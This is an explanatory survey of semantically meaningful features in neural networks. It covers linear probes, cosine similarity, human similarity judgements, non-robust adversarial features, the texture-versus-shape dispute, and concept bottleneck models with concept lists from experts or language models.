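# Semantically meaningful features in vision and language models

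## What a semantic feature is and why people want models to have them

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last produces an answer, such as "frog" or the next word of a text. The list of numbers at each layer is the network's *representation* of the input, also called an embedding when it stands for a whole word, text or image. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, either as one of those numbers or as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted mix of several. Many of the numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name. *Semantic features* are those with a meaning people recognise, such as "curved beak" or "animal",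 and researchers study both these features and ways of getting more of them.

### Where the idea comes from

Image search programs of the 1990s compared pictures by colour, texture and local shape. They treated two photographs as alike if both had the same shades of blue in their upper parts. This helped to find outdoor scenes, but nothing in the method represented sky. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) used the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between what a program can extract from the pixels and what the picture means to the person searching. They blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise this gap.

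The idea is older in the study of language. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces it to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood described each word by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity and control. "Heartbreak", for example, became the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Around the same time, the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth observed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A word can therefore be described without ratings, by counting which words occur near it. In Wikipedia text, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. The same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital", and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information".

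Each of these counts has an obvious name, the neighbouring word, but a full list has tens of thousands of entries, nearly all zero. Later methods learn much shorter lists, a few hundred numbers per word, but these numbers have no names. Image networks also represent their inputs with unnamed numbers. *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) ran 120 animal photographs through an image classifier and kept the last layer before the output, which gave 4,096 numbers for each photograph.

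### Two ways to read a list of numbers

A *linear probe* tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation can pick out a given property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) freeze the network and train a small classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on h, the list of numbers from one layer. For each category, W holds one weight per number in h, and b holds a constant. Softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, so the probe measures the representation without altering the network.

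A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily usable form, but not that the network relies on it or that training put it there. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for handwritten digits, passing images through untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

*Cosine similarity* compares two representations by multiplying the two lists position by position, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths: cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). The result is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the three Wikipedia counts above, "digital" and "information" have a similarity of 0.996, even though the counts for "information" are about twice as large, while "cherry" and "information" have a similarity of 0.018.

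### Three senses of "semantic"

The two readings can conflict. For example, an imaginary model might give each of five items two numbers. The first number is positive for red things and negative for green ones, and the second is positive for animals and negative for vehicles.

| Item | Original | Mixed (sum, difference) | Stretched (second number × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | (5, 1) | (6, 4) | (5, 10) |
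| Fire engine | (5, −1) | (4, 6) | (5, −10) |
| Frog | (−5, 1) | (−4, −6) | (−5, 10) |
| Grasshopper | (−4, 1) | (−3, −5) | (−4, 10) |
| Green tractor | (−5, −1) | (−6, −4) | (−5, −10) |

In the original version, a probe for "animal or vehicle" gets all five items right by ignoring the first number and checking the sign of the second. But the colour numbers are bigger, so colour determines which items are close together. The ladybird's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is the fire engine, at 0.92, while its similarity to the frog is −0.92. The tractor's nearest neighbour is the frog.

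Whether this model has a semantic feature for "animal" depends on which of three things one means.

A feature is *nameable* if a person who looks at what makes its value go up or down can put a word to it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses this sense when it defines interpretability as the degree of alignment with concepts people can interpret. The original vectors have nameable features, since anyone could label the second number "animal".

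A representation can be *useful for human categories*, which a linear probe measures by finding a mix of the representation's numbers that predicts a given category. This reverses naming, where one starts with a single number and looks for a word that describes it. Researchers who build image generators often treat features with better probe results as "more semantically meaningful", a habit that *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) documents and questions. *REPA-G* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for features that cluster into concept-level groups. The original vectors pass the probe but would fail this stricter test, because clustering would group them by color, into red things and green things.

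Finally, a representation can be *human-like in similarity*, meaning that it places items people find alike close together. The original vectors place a ladybird closer to a fire engine than to a frog, so they are not human-like in this sense if people think the ladybird has more in common with the frog.

The other columns of the table show more ways that a feature can be semantic in one sense but not another. The mixed column replaces each pair of numbers with their sum and difference. All cosines stay the same, and a probe still works perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, but neither number can be labelled "animal" any more because both mostly follow colour. Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of change to a real image classifier by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, where a unit is one position in the layer's output. The number of distinct concepts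 that matched a single unit fell by 80%. In a separate run, they retrained the layers above and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so losing nameable units barely affected accuracy.

Multiplying the second number by ten also adds no information, but it reverses the order of similarity, so the ladybird is now closer to the frog (0.6) than to the fire engine (−0.6). Even when a model's similarities resemble human ones, its individual numbers may not match concepts we can name. A random rotation like the one Zhou and colleagues used leaves every cosine unchanged, even if few single units still match a concept afterwards.

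Arbitrary stretching also happens outside toy examples. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that make predictions by multiplying two sets of vectors, such as users and films. Under one common training objective, stretching a dimension in one set and shrinking it in the other changes the cosines within each set but leaves every prediction the same. In an extreme case, the cosine between every pair of different items was zero. The proof holds only for linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. A cosine is therefore weak evidence of meaning unless someone has compared it with human judgements.

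### The odd-one-out task and the noise ceiling

A common way to make that comparison is the *odd-one-out task*, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This avoids numerical ratings, which different people may use differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) derives a model's choice by finding the pair with the highest cosine similarity and taking the remaining item as the odd one out. For ladybird, frog and fire engine, the original vectors pair the ladybird with the fire engine, so the frog is the odd one out. With the stretched vectors it is the fire engine, which most people would presumably pick too. The paper also fits a linear transformation to people's choices and then scores the transformed vectors on new images. This is also called linear probing, but it tests whether human similarity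 judgments can be recovered from the representation, not whether the cosines between the original vectors already match them.

Whether two items belong together depends on the third item. A frog and a ladybird belong together when the third item is a tractor, but less clearly when it is a grasshopper. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people group them together across many different third items.

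People sometimes disagree, which limits how high any model can score. Suppose ten people judge three triplets. For frog, grasshopper and fire engine, all ten leave out the fire engine. For ladybird, frog and fire engine, nine leave out the fire engine and one leaves out the frog. For ladybird, frog and grasshopper, six leave out the frog because the others are insects, and four leave out the ladybird because it is red. A model that always gave the most common answer would match 25 of the 30 choices. This 83% is the *noise ceiling*, the highest score possible for a model that gives one fixed answer per triplet. The original vectors match 15 choices (50%) and the stretched ones match 23 (77%). Guessing would match about 33%.

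Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, compute the ceiling in the same way for the largest collection of such choices, 4.70 million judgements on 1,854 kinds of object. Their estimate of about 68% is slightly too high because the calculation always uses whichever answer happened to be most frequent in the sample. When the same person saw a triplet again after a short interval, the answers matched 86% of the time. Memory may explain some of that consistency, but it suggests that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

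A model can score above the level of human agreement if its target is the majority answer for each triplet. The toy model could then reach 100% even though people agreed with one another only 83% of the time. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports a score above human agreement and explains it this way.

What counts as "human-like" also depends on what people are asked. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version of the task with separate instructions for appearance, function and the settings in which objects occur. If people were asked only about colour, their answers would agree with the original toy vectors.

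### What people hope to gain

Practitioners give several reasons for wanting semantic features, and they call for different tests.

One reason people want semantic features is to inspect a model's decisions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) imagine a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis from x-rays, who wants to know whether a narrow joint space contributed to a severe grade. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them, so it produces a score for each concept that she can check. Inspection succeeds if those scores agree with what experts mark on new x-rays, and if changing a score affects the grade as the explanation implies. Koh and colleagues caution that agreement with experts can mislead, because a model can predict a concept accurately without detecting it when the test images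 share accidental correlations with the training images.

The same radiologist may notice that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image. She can then correct the bone-spur score and let the model recompute the grade, which is called an *intervention*. Interventions succeed if the model gives fewer wrong grades after as many corrections as she has time to make. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) accounts for this limit by capping how many concepts a person may correct per case. The corrected model should be compared with an ordinary model without concepts, because corrections that only recover the accuracy lost to the bottleneck are no improvement over that model. Correcting the score for swelling can improve the grade even if swelling only predicts arthritis and doesn't cause it.

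Others hope semantic features will help models learn from few examples and stay accurate when conditions change. If one ladybird in the original toy vectors is labelled "animal", its closest match is the fire engine. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a standard image classifier, which placed lizards near plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Researchers can test for improvement by comparing a network with added semantic structure to the same network without it, measuring accuracy with a single labelled image per category and accuracy on images from a different population than the training set. With concept bottlenecks, they can also count how many fewer training images the model needs to match an ordinary one, though a fair comparison would include the work of labelling the concepts.

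A more recent reason to want semantic features is faster training. Diffusion transformers, a type of image generator, learn to turn random noise into pictures. Developers can shorten this training by also training one of the generator's middle layers to match the features of a separate, already trained image encoder. The method succeeds in practice if the generator reaches the same image quality with less computation, but that alone would not show that the features helped because they were semantic. If that were the reason, encoders whose features separate human categories better should also help more, and *What matters for Representation Alignment* disputes that they do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, find instead that the method helps where a linear readout of the generator's own layer cannot recover the encoder's features.

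The most ambitious reason is to specify in human terms what a model should do. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The earlier *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery in a courtyard, but the only way in is through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. A program that infers her preferences from her route, and assumes she knows every route, will conclude that she likes fast food better. In simulated mazes, the standard method made this mistake with confidence, while a version that also estimated which shortcuts the walker recognised avoided it.

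The program succeeds if it can infer what a person wants, even when she represents the situation differently from the program, and then act on it in new places. This was easier in the mazes because the researchers supplied the candidate concepts by hand, such as whether the walker recognised shortcuts. A vision or language model would have to learn its concepts from training data or labels.

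## Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

Image classifiers can score well by using patterns that people cannot see, or patterns that people can see but would not use to decide what an object is. These findings are the best-studied reasons to doubt the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that capable models will learn human concepts unaided, as some researchers expect. If ordinary training already produced meaningful features, nobody would need to build them into a model.

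### Patterns too faint to see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person while a classifier labels it "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these failures come from real patterns in the images that help predict the label but that people don't perceive. Researchers had previously treated such failures mostly as defects of the classifier, caused for instance by overfitting to a limited training set.

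Their definitions cover two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. This definition is broader than usual because it includes functions that no network computes.

- A feature is *useful* if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over the dataset. Its value then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
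- It is *robustly useful* if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The minimum runs over every change δ that an attacker may make, such as all changes below a certain size.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if ρ is clearly above zero but the average under attack falls below zero.

Suppose a feature f is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the labels are also 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the permitted changes to an image can move f by at most 0.1, an attack can lower the average of f times the label only to 0.9, so the feature is robust. If they can move f by 2, the average can fall to −1, and an attacker can give every cat the feature value of a dog. Ordinary training rewards any correlation with the label, so it does not specifically favour robust features.

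To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, nothing else could help. They took a photograph x, picked a target class t, and searched for a nearly identical image that an already trained classifier C would assign to t:

x_adv = argmin L_C(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L_C is the classifier's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and ε caps the size of the change. The researchers then labelled the new image t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat". They trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They chose the target class at random in one version of the dataset and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat".

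| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-rule scores are lower but are stronger evidence, because the visible features in that version are consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier that relied on those features would label the test dogs "cat" and score near zero.

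In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. They started with a classifier that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which each training image is altered by the most damaging small change an attack can find. For each photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until this classifier's last hidden layer represented the two almost identically. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had good accuracy and substantial resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary classifier to adjust the images, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

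### The argument for building in human priors

Ilyas and colleagues drew a conclusion about interpretability from these results. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could recognise it.
2. Image datasets contain predictive features that people cannot perceive.
3. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way rely on them.
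4. A faithful explanation has to mention what the classifier relies on, and a humanly meaningful one can mention only what people recognise.
5. No explanation of such a classifier can therefore be both, and tidying up the explanation afterwards just hides part of what the classifier uses.
6. Getting both requires changing what the model learns, by putting human assumptions, or *priors*, into its training.

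The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Most of the comments concern steps 2 and 3.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label result. Visible features are initially uncorrelated with random labels, so even a slight change to them from the alteration can create a correlation that a new classifier could learn. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said this was a main reason for making the fixed-rule set, where visible features correlate strongly with the wrong label and a small change cannot reverse that. Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows a gap in the definitions. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as "useful but non-robust", even though everything predictive in it is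 visible. The fixed-rule result also helps here, because a classifier that learned such a mixture would associate the visible part with the wrong label and fail the test.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier. They don't fool other classifiers, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only to show that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, not to explain every one.

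Eric Wallace's comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that models can learn from wrong labels in other settings too. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues see this as the same process, in which labels pass on useful features. They give the example of a mediocre model that labels anything with a green background "frog". A second model trained on those labels then gets some real frogs right. But a green background is a *shortcut cue* that anyone can see, so the evidence that a feature is invisible to people comes from the tiny size of the alterations, not from the wrong labels alone.

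Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later questioned what "useful" should mean. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features and compared each with a network trained the same way on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, networks trained with labels kept 65% of the original accuracy, while representations from a diffusion model, which learns without labels, kept only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of training and reveal little about the images themselves. That conclusion narrows step 2 but leaves the argument intact for classifiers trained on labels. The results also don't show that training without labels avoids the problem, because the features were extracted from classifiers trained on labels.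 Adversarial examples made under one way of training rarely fooled models trained in another, so each way may have its own shortcuts.

Two other papers trace the fragility partly to how networks encode features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, recognisable ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the fragility to overlap between features. This overlap arises when a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper measured about twice as much overlap in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones, but this comparison doesn't establish whether overlap causes fragility or the reverse. If either account is right, some features that seem meaningless are recognisable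 ones that the network separates poorly, and separating them better might help as much as adding a prior.

Step 6 is also weaker than it may seem. Ilyas and colleagues tested only the prior that small changes to the pixels shouldn't matter, which doesn't specify features such as beaks or ears. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that imposing this prior can bring the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive closer to the visible difference between the classes. It doesn't stop the classifier from relying on robust, visible cues that people don't use.

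### Texture and shape

Elephant skin is one such cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, recognise an elephant by its skin or by its outline. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The source pictures covered 16 categories, and all four networks tested had classified every one correctly.

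People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of the 16 categories. They were told there was no right answer. The *shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Networks trained on ImageNet may rely on texture partly because they can classify many of its photographs without using shape. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. That figure fell to 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images reached a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its architecture.

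The network trained only on stylised images was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.2% against 76.1% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. It handled nearly every kind of distortion better, except blur. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7% and made the network more useful for locating objects. Changing the training data had therefore introduced a human prior, that surface pattern shouldn't decide the category, without anyone naming a concept.

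### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The first is that the "textures" also carry colour and pieces of outline. The second is that they fill the background as well as the object, so they cover more area than the shape. The third is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly supports the second objection. Removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as stylised training did.

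Burgert and colleagues therefore stopped using conflicting cues and degraded one cue at a time. They damaged shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and damaged texture by smoothing out fine detail. The table shows the share of original accuracy kept in each case.

| | Shape: 3 × 3 grid shuffled | Shape: 6 × 6 grid shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
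| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape (parts and short contours) and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, a 2021 model trained to place images and their captions near each other, came closest to people.

But the two treatments weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described images with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They defined the damage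 from a treatment as 1 − J(treated) / J(clean). At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that these CNNs rely more on texture.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments, using a blur that softens outlines, and a warp instead of shuffling. At their example settings, before any matching for damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more from the blur than from the warp. The new treatments may explain as much of the reversal as the matching does. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, testing networks on separate, cleaner images of shapes and textures. A standard ResNet-50 was almost evenly balanced, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

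So it is still an open question whether a plain CNN depends more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs. There is little dispute that it uses visual information differently from people, since the 28% and 76% in the table come from the critics of the texture-bias claim.

### Larger models and models that use language

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so users can ask about a picture in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the cue-conflict images with a multiple-choice question and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, the image encoder in many of them, scored about 60%. Rewording the prompt could move a model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, so the score depends partly on the question and not just on the encoder. Language may also help during training.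 In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image classifiers trained with guidance from language shifted from texture towards shape.

Models do worse on harder tests. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape that people spot easily. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even when prompted to look for it. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified it in 14%, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict images.

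The best model in that test, at 36%, was a ResNet-50 whose training images began blurred, grey and low in contrast and gradually sharpened, to mimic how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The same training on another large photo collection raised the network's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70%, with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. A version between the two kept 39% accuracy under a strong adversarial attack, compared with 11% for the ordinary network, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) likewise report better robustness after training models on human-like similarities. These results support using human priors, which both methods added without a list of concepts.

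*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested models on full-colour pictures and on bare silhouettes. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% with full-colour pictures to 49% with silhouettes, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78% to 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65% to 53%. The results are more mixed than the paper's claims that the collapse is universal and that scale doesn't fix it. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost nothing (27.6% to 27.4%), open-weight models lost only about one point on average on a set of thin objects, and the evidence on scale comes from open-weight models of at most 26 billion parameters. All the proprietary models named here have since had successors, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

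### Checking a model for such cues

Practitioners first have to decide which cues are legitimate for their task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on different kinds of images, the classifiers for medical images relied heavily on colour and those for aerial and satellite images on texture. A pathologist may well want a model to use the colour of a stain, but a green background is less likely to be a legitimate cue for "frog".

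The simplest way to check a suspected cue is to build images in which it conflicts with the right answer. The results are usually summarised as shape bias, which is shape accuracy divided by the sum of shape and texture accuracy. This ratio can mislead. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on which labels the model is allowed to use. On the standard cue-conflict images, ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture when they could use all their labels, which implies a shape bias of 16%. When they were restricted to a preselected few, the averages were 20% and 30%, which imply a shape bias of 40%. It is safer to report both accuracies over the full set of labels, and to confirm that people can recognise both cues in the images.

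Weakening a cue shows how much the model depends on it in more ordinary images, but a large drop in accuracy may only mean that the treatment destroyed a lot of information or introduced artefacts. Testing several treatments at several strengths, and comparing the model with people, gives a better idea of how much it depends on the cue. Silhouettes isolate the outline, but they also remove the contours inside an object and look unlike anything in most training sets, so a model may score low because the images are unfamiliar.

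A probe can test whether a model contains shape information. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes that separated objects from their backgrounds in natural images still worked for many models after the textures were randomised. Probes do not show whether a model uses this information when it classifies.

Unlike these checks, adversarial attacks can find a cue that nobody has thought of, because they search for small changes that alter the model's answer. A weak attack may find nothing even when the model is vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on "robust" images, which had seemed resistant, had only limited resistance to a stronger set of attacks. Attacks limited to small pixel changes also miss large, visible shortcuts such as the green background. To test whether the changes carry predictive features or only exploit a quirk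 of one classifier, a practitioner can repeat the fixed-rule experiment and train a new model on the altered images. If the new model classifies ordinary photographs accurately, that would show that the changes carry predictive features, but it wouldn't identify those features.

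## Choosing the concepts and labelling the data

One way to steer a classifier away from unwanted cues is to choose its concepts in advance and train it to recognise them. This requires a list of concepts and labels showing which of them are present in each training image. Mistakes in either can go unnoticed, because a model may still reach good accuracy with a poor list or wrong labels.

### Lists from experts

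A list of concepts is well justified if specialists already use it for the same decision. Koh and colleagues took their knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a medical study in which radiologists recorded 18 findings besides the overall grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They kept ten and dropped the other eight, including cysts and calcium deposits, which were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The model had too few examples to learn these findings from, and including them made its predicted grades less accurate. As a result, the model has no score for cysts that a radiologist could correct.

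Existing records can also have gaps. The radiologists had assessed most of the findings only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee, so Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. As a result, the concepts couldn't distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, and the researchers merged the two grades.

The other standard example is CUB, a bird dataset from Caltech with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Birders use attributes like these to tell species apart, but crowdworkers without that expertise labelled the photographs.

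### Attributes shared across classes

A list of concepts chosen by experts usually serves one task, but general attributes can serve many and can even describe classes that have no training images. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) chose 64 attributes for shape ("is cylindrical"), parts ("has wheel") and material ("is furry"), and had crowdworkers label objects from 20 classes. A classifier can then recognise a class it never saw from a description of that class's attributes.

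1. Train one classifier per attribute on photographs of the familiar classes.
2. Describe each new class by its attributes, without any photographs.
3. Predict the attributes of a new photograph and choose the class with the nearest description.

Suppose the attributes are four legs, horns, fur and wheels. A goat is described as (1, 1, 1, 0) and a carriage as (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the predictions for a photograph are (1, 0, 1, 0), perhaps because the horns are hard to see. They differ from the goat's description in one place and from the carriage's in three, so the answer is "goat".

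This method correctly classified 32.5% of images from 12 new classes, compared with about 8% for random guessing if the classes were equally common. A classifier using ordinary image features of the time needed about eight labelled photographs per class to match this accuracy. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) took their descriptions from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals. Their system also needed no training images of the animals it had to recognise.

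The method fails if an attribute classifier learns something other than its attribute. Nearly all the wheels in Farhadi and colleagues' training photographs were on metal vehicles, so a "wheel" classifier could succeed by detecting metal and then miss the wheels of a wooden carriage. To prevent this, they kept only image features that could distinguish, for instance, cars with visible wheels from cars without. Accuracy from descriptions rose from 25.2% to the 32.5% reported above.

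### Properties people list for a word

Psychologists use a more open-ended method, asking people to list properties of the thing a word names, such as "is round" or "is sour". The answers show what people find important about it, including what they know from senses other than sight. These lists are slow to collect, however, and cover few words.

Silberer (2015), in *Learning Visually Grounded Meaning Representations*, extended the coverage by training classifiers for 636 visual attributes on nearly 700,000 images. The classifiers' predictions could replace the human-written properties in models of word meaning without a critical loss of information. This works best for properties visible in a photograph, since a classifier could at most infer that a lemon is sour from recognising the lemon.

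### Lists written by a language model

A language model can write a list of concepts for any set of class names. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts per class to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They included two worked examples in each prompt and ran it twice because GPT-3's answers vary.

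For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one run produced 177 concepts, from "four wheels" to "a gas station". Five filters then shortened the list.

| Filter | What it removes | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Overlap with class names | Cosine similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
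| Duplication | Similarity above 0.9 to a concept already listed | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Absence from the images | Average of CLIP's five highest scores below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "legs" | 147 |
| Failure to learn | Trained score too unlike CLIP's (similarity below 0.45) | "a crew", "a wheel" | 142 |

The overlap filter prevents the model from using the concept "cat" to explain why it classified an image as a cat. But it also removed "animal" for being too similar to "dog", although "animal" would help separate the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes. "Legs" failed the fourth filter even though the dataset contains horses and deer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP gives low scores on CIFAR's small, coarse images, so this filter partly measures how well CLIP detects a concept rather than whether the images contain it.

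Their main models used 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 211 for CUB and 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When they regenerated the ImageNet concept list, accuracy barely changed (71.89% against 71.95%), but the explanations for the same image used partly different concepts. This makes it harder to treat an explanation as the reason for a decision.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, generate far more text and then select from it. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, another model splits them into short phrases, and a program deletes the class names. From the candidates S for a class, a search looks for a fixed number of phrases C with a high value of

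F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen phrases c. D(c) is higher if c matches the images of only a few classes. It is 0 for a phrase tied to one class and −ln 4, or about −1.39, for one that fits four classes equally. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate s and the closest chosen phrase, which favours a varied selection. α and β weight the two sums. The language model can still misinterpret class names. For example, GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower "bird of paradise".

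Later papers have mostly kept the label-free method. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest x-rays with GPT-4o, a 50-character limit and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to write separate concept lists for broad and narrow classes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 with the earlier prompts, but repeats the whole process five times to check how similar the lists are.

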